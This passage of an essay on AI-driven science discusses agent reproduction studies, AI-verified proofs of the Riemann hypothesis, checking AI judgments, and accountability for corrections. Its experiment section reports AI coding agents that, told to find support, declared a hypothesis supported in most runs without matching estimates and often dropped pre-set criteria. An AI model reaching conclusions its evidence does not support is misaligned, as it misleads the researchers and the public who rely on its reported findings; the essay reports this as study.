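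The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now old. The choice of model affected performance far more than the software around it, so newer models may well reason better. The labels cover only what the agents wrote down, and an agent may use evidence without mentioning it. The figures also don't show how often human scientists would make the same mistakes on these tasks.

### An instruction that changed the verdict

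An agent can also analyse data competently and then draw a conclusion that its estimates don't support. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, a companion to the 221-task reproduction test by Alizadeh and colleagues, examines the two steps separately. Claude Code and Codex each ran 20 independent analyses of whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Both agents then repeated the work with an added instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

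| Agent | Instruction | Estimates significantly in favour of the hypothesis | Runs that declared it supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code | Find support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | Neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex | Find support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed no more than chance could explain, but its verdicts reversed. It seldom lowered its standards openly. Under the neutral instruction, 11 of its 20 plans specified what would count as support, for example that at least four of six effects be negative and statistically significant. Under the other instruction, only eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the other 12 runs declared the hypothesis supported.

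The instruction asked for supportive results, so the reversal partly shows that the agents did as they were told, and the experiment covered only one question. The agents' estimates and verdicts did not clearly change when they were told that they believed the hypothesis. In the study by Miao and colleagues, agents did follow their assigned beliefs, but they chose one analysis to report after trying 100.

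People's conclusions don't always match their estimates either. Among the 73 human teams, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

Researchers can prevent much of this by setting the rule before the analysis and having an ordinary program apply it. The verdict is then a calculation that anyone can repeat. Somebody still has to choose the rule, and they can't calculate whether support should require three significant effects out of six or four.

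### Understanding and correctness

People may not understand a conclusion even when it is certainly correct. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues that philosophers could once treat discovery and understanding as a single activity, because people had to understand something to discover it. AI can separate the two. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that, after the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Kevin Buzzard remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

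Mathematicians have long valued some correct proofs much more than others. In the 1820s Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois later developed a theory that explains which equations have such a formula. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Abel's original proof is now essentially forgotten, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra.

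Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians absorb and accept it, and eventually including it in textbooks in its most natural form. These stages used to go together, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress. AI greatly speeds up the first two stages, and Tao expects correct proofs to accumulate faster than mathematicians can absorb them. He suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

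Many mathematicians share this concern. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which has more than 2,600 signatures. The declaration describes proofs as valuable both for their certainty and for helping people understand why a conclusion is true. It suggests that mathematical organizations might require human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools find. It also warns that researchers may come to prefer questions that suit automation over questions that experts consider important. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who supports the declaration, describes the goal of mathematical research as human understanding of mathematics (Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

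De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something which gives people no insight is not a proof at all. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". Whatever we call it, the Lean code establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and anyone whose theorem depended on the hypothesis can now rely on it. But mathematicians who want to extend the argument, or find out which of its steps would work elsewhere, need more than the code.

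But an explanation can come later. Mathematicians published a shorter, human-checked version of the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and the Riemann proof already has a much shorter rewrite. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* provides an automatically generated map of the fields of mathematics that the proof draws on. The map may help readers navigate the proof, although Zador is not a mathematician and warns them to be cautious.

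The records of an AI system's work could help too. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), an online thread about AI-written proofs, Tao worried that these proofs lack the insights people gain from comparing strategies and learning from failed attempts. Eric Vergo replied that an AI system's failed attempts and changes of strategy can all be stored, whereas people forget theirs. Tao agreed that these records can be valuable, and said that when he worked with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, the intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than the final results.

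A written account of a proof does not necessarily explain it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the prose version of the Riemann proof is about 60,000 pages long, and that Levent Alpöge has since admitted he was joking when he said 250,000. Even 60,000 pages is far too long for most readers. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years. Tao adds that AI-written prose can be too smooth. Human authors tend to slow down or apologise where they found an argument hard, which shows readers where to concentrate, but a polished AI text may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

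An AI-written explanation can also be wrong, and Lean's kernel doesn't check it. One test would be whether people who have studied the explanation can use the method to prove something new. Lean could check the new proof, but the test would take much longer than checking the original proof.

### Does the judgment have to be human?

AI systems may not remain bad at these judgments. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites a July 2026 lecture by the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, who predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, including proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. AI models have already corrected experts on questions of meaning, for example by finding mistakes in the reviewed formal statements of *Annals of Mathematics* theorems. Much of the evidence that AI interprets results badly comes from older models.

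Human judgment is not a reliable standard either. In the pager study, researchers missed thousands of reboot messages, and pairs of experts who ranked attempts to repeat machine-learning experiments agreed only weakly.

A better argument for caution is that judgments are harder to check than proofs. People can accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust because a kernel can check it with little computation. If the same system decides that a word count measures anger, or that a finding from one country applies in another, no comparable check exists. Ding and colleagues cite an early example from 2023: the developers of ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct results from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. A second model may help, but it may share the first one's errors. Anyone who relies on such a judgment therefore has to trust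 the system, which the other checks made unnecessary.

A track record can justify some of that trust. Suppose an AI system predicts whether each of 1,000 findings will hold in another country, and researchers test a random 50 of the predictions. If 45 are right, the system's accuracy on all 1,000 is probably between 79% and 96%. That would be good enough for many purposes without testing the other 950.

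This works only when a judgment leads to a prediction that people can test reasonably soon. It may take decades to learn whether a research question was worth asking. Other judgments depend on values as well as facts. Whether one extra vaccination is worth 17 messages depends on what else the clinic could do with the money and on how much patients mind being texted. Even if an AI system estimated all of these effects accurately, the clinic and its patients would still have good reason to want the final say.

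### Who acts when a check fails

The last premise of the argument for AI science was that when a check fails, people and AI systems change what they believe and what they build on. In the pager case, four days after Pury published her analysis, the authors conceded that she was right, according to Pacific Standard's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*. The A-Lab's correction came almost two years after its critics published their analysis.

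Automated checks can find problems faster than people can deal with them. If an editor spent two hours on each of the 3,460 economics articles in which an AI workflow flagged discrepancies, the work would take nearly four years. Someone has to decide which to look at first, and the size of a discrepancy is a poor guide. A large error in an appendix may affect nothing else, while a script that slightly overcounts vaccinations could mislead a health service that is about to pay for reminders. An AI system can suggest an order, but it needs information about how people plan to use each result. Tao thinks journals could use AI tools to filter submissions, but does not believe that journals can do without human referees.

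The next step is to correct the record. The authors need a chance to reply, because the flag may be a mistake, and the journal has to choose between a correction and a retraction. The shared graph that Tomašev and colleagues propose could identify all the work that relies on a failed finding. Withdrawing that work automatically would go too far, because a claim that fails one replication may still be true. Somebody has to weigh the failed test against the rest of the evidence.

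Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. Ríos-García and colleagues point out that human scientists work under peer review and risk their reputations, while AI agents face no such constraints. Under the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of their published work, even when they use automated techniques. This gives authors a reason to check what they publish, but could also lead them to accept responsibility for arguments they can't follow.

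One solution is for people to vouch only for what they have examined. The Lean and Mathlib communities did this for the Riemann hypothesis, vouching for the formal statement and the computer checks and leaving others to explain the mathematics. For the reminder study, an analyst could vouch for the code and a public health specialist for the use of clinic records to measure vaccination, while the health service took responsibility for deciding to send the messages. If it turned out that the reminders had only drawn patients away from pharmacies, the specialist would have to explain why clinic records had seemed good enough, and the health service would have to decide whether to stop the messages.
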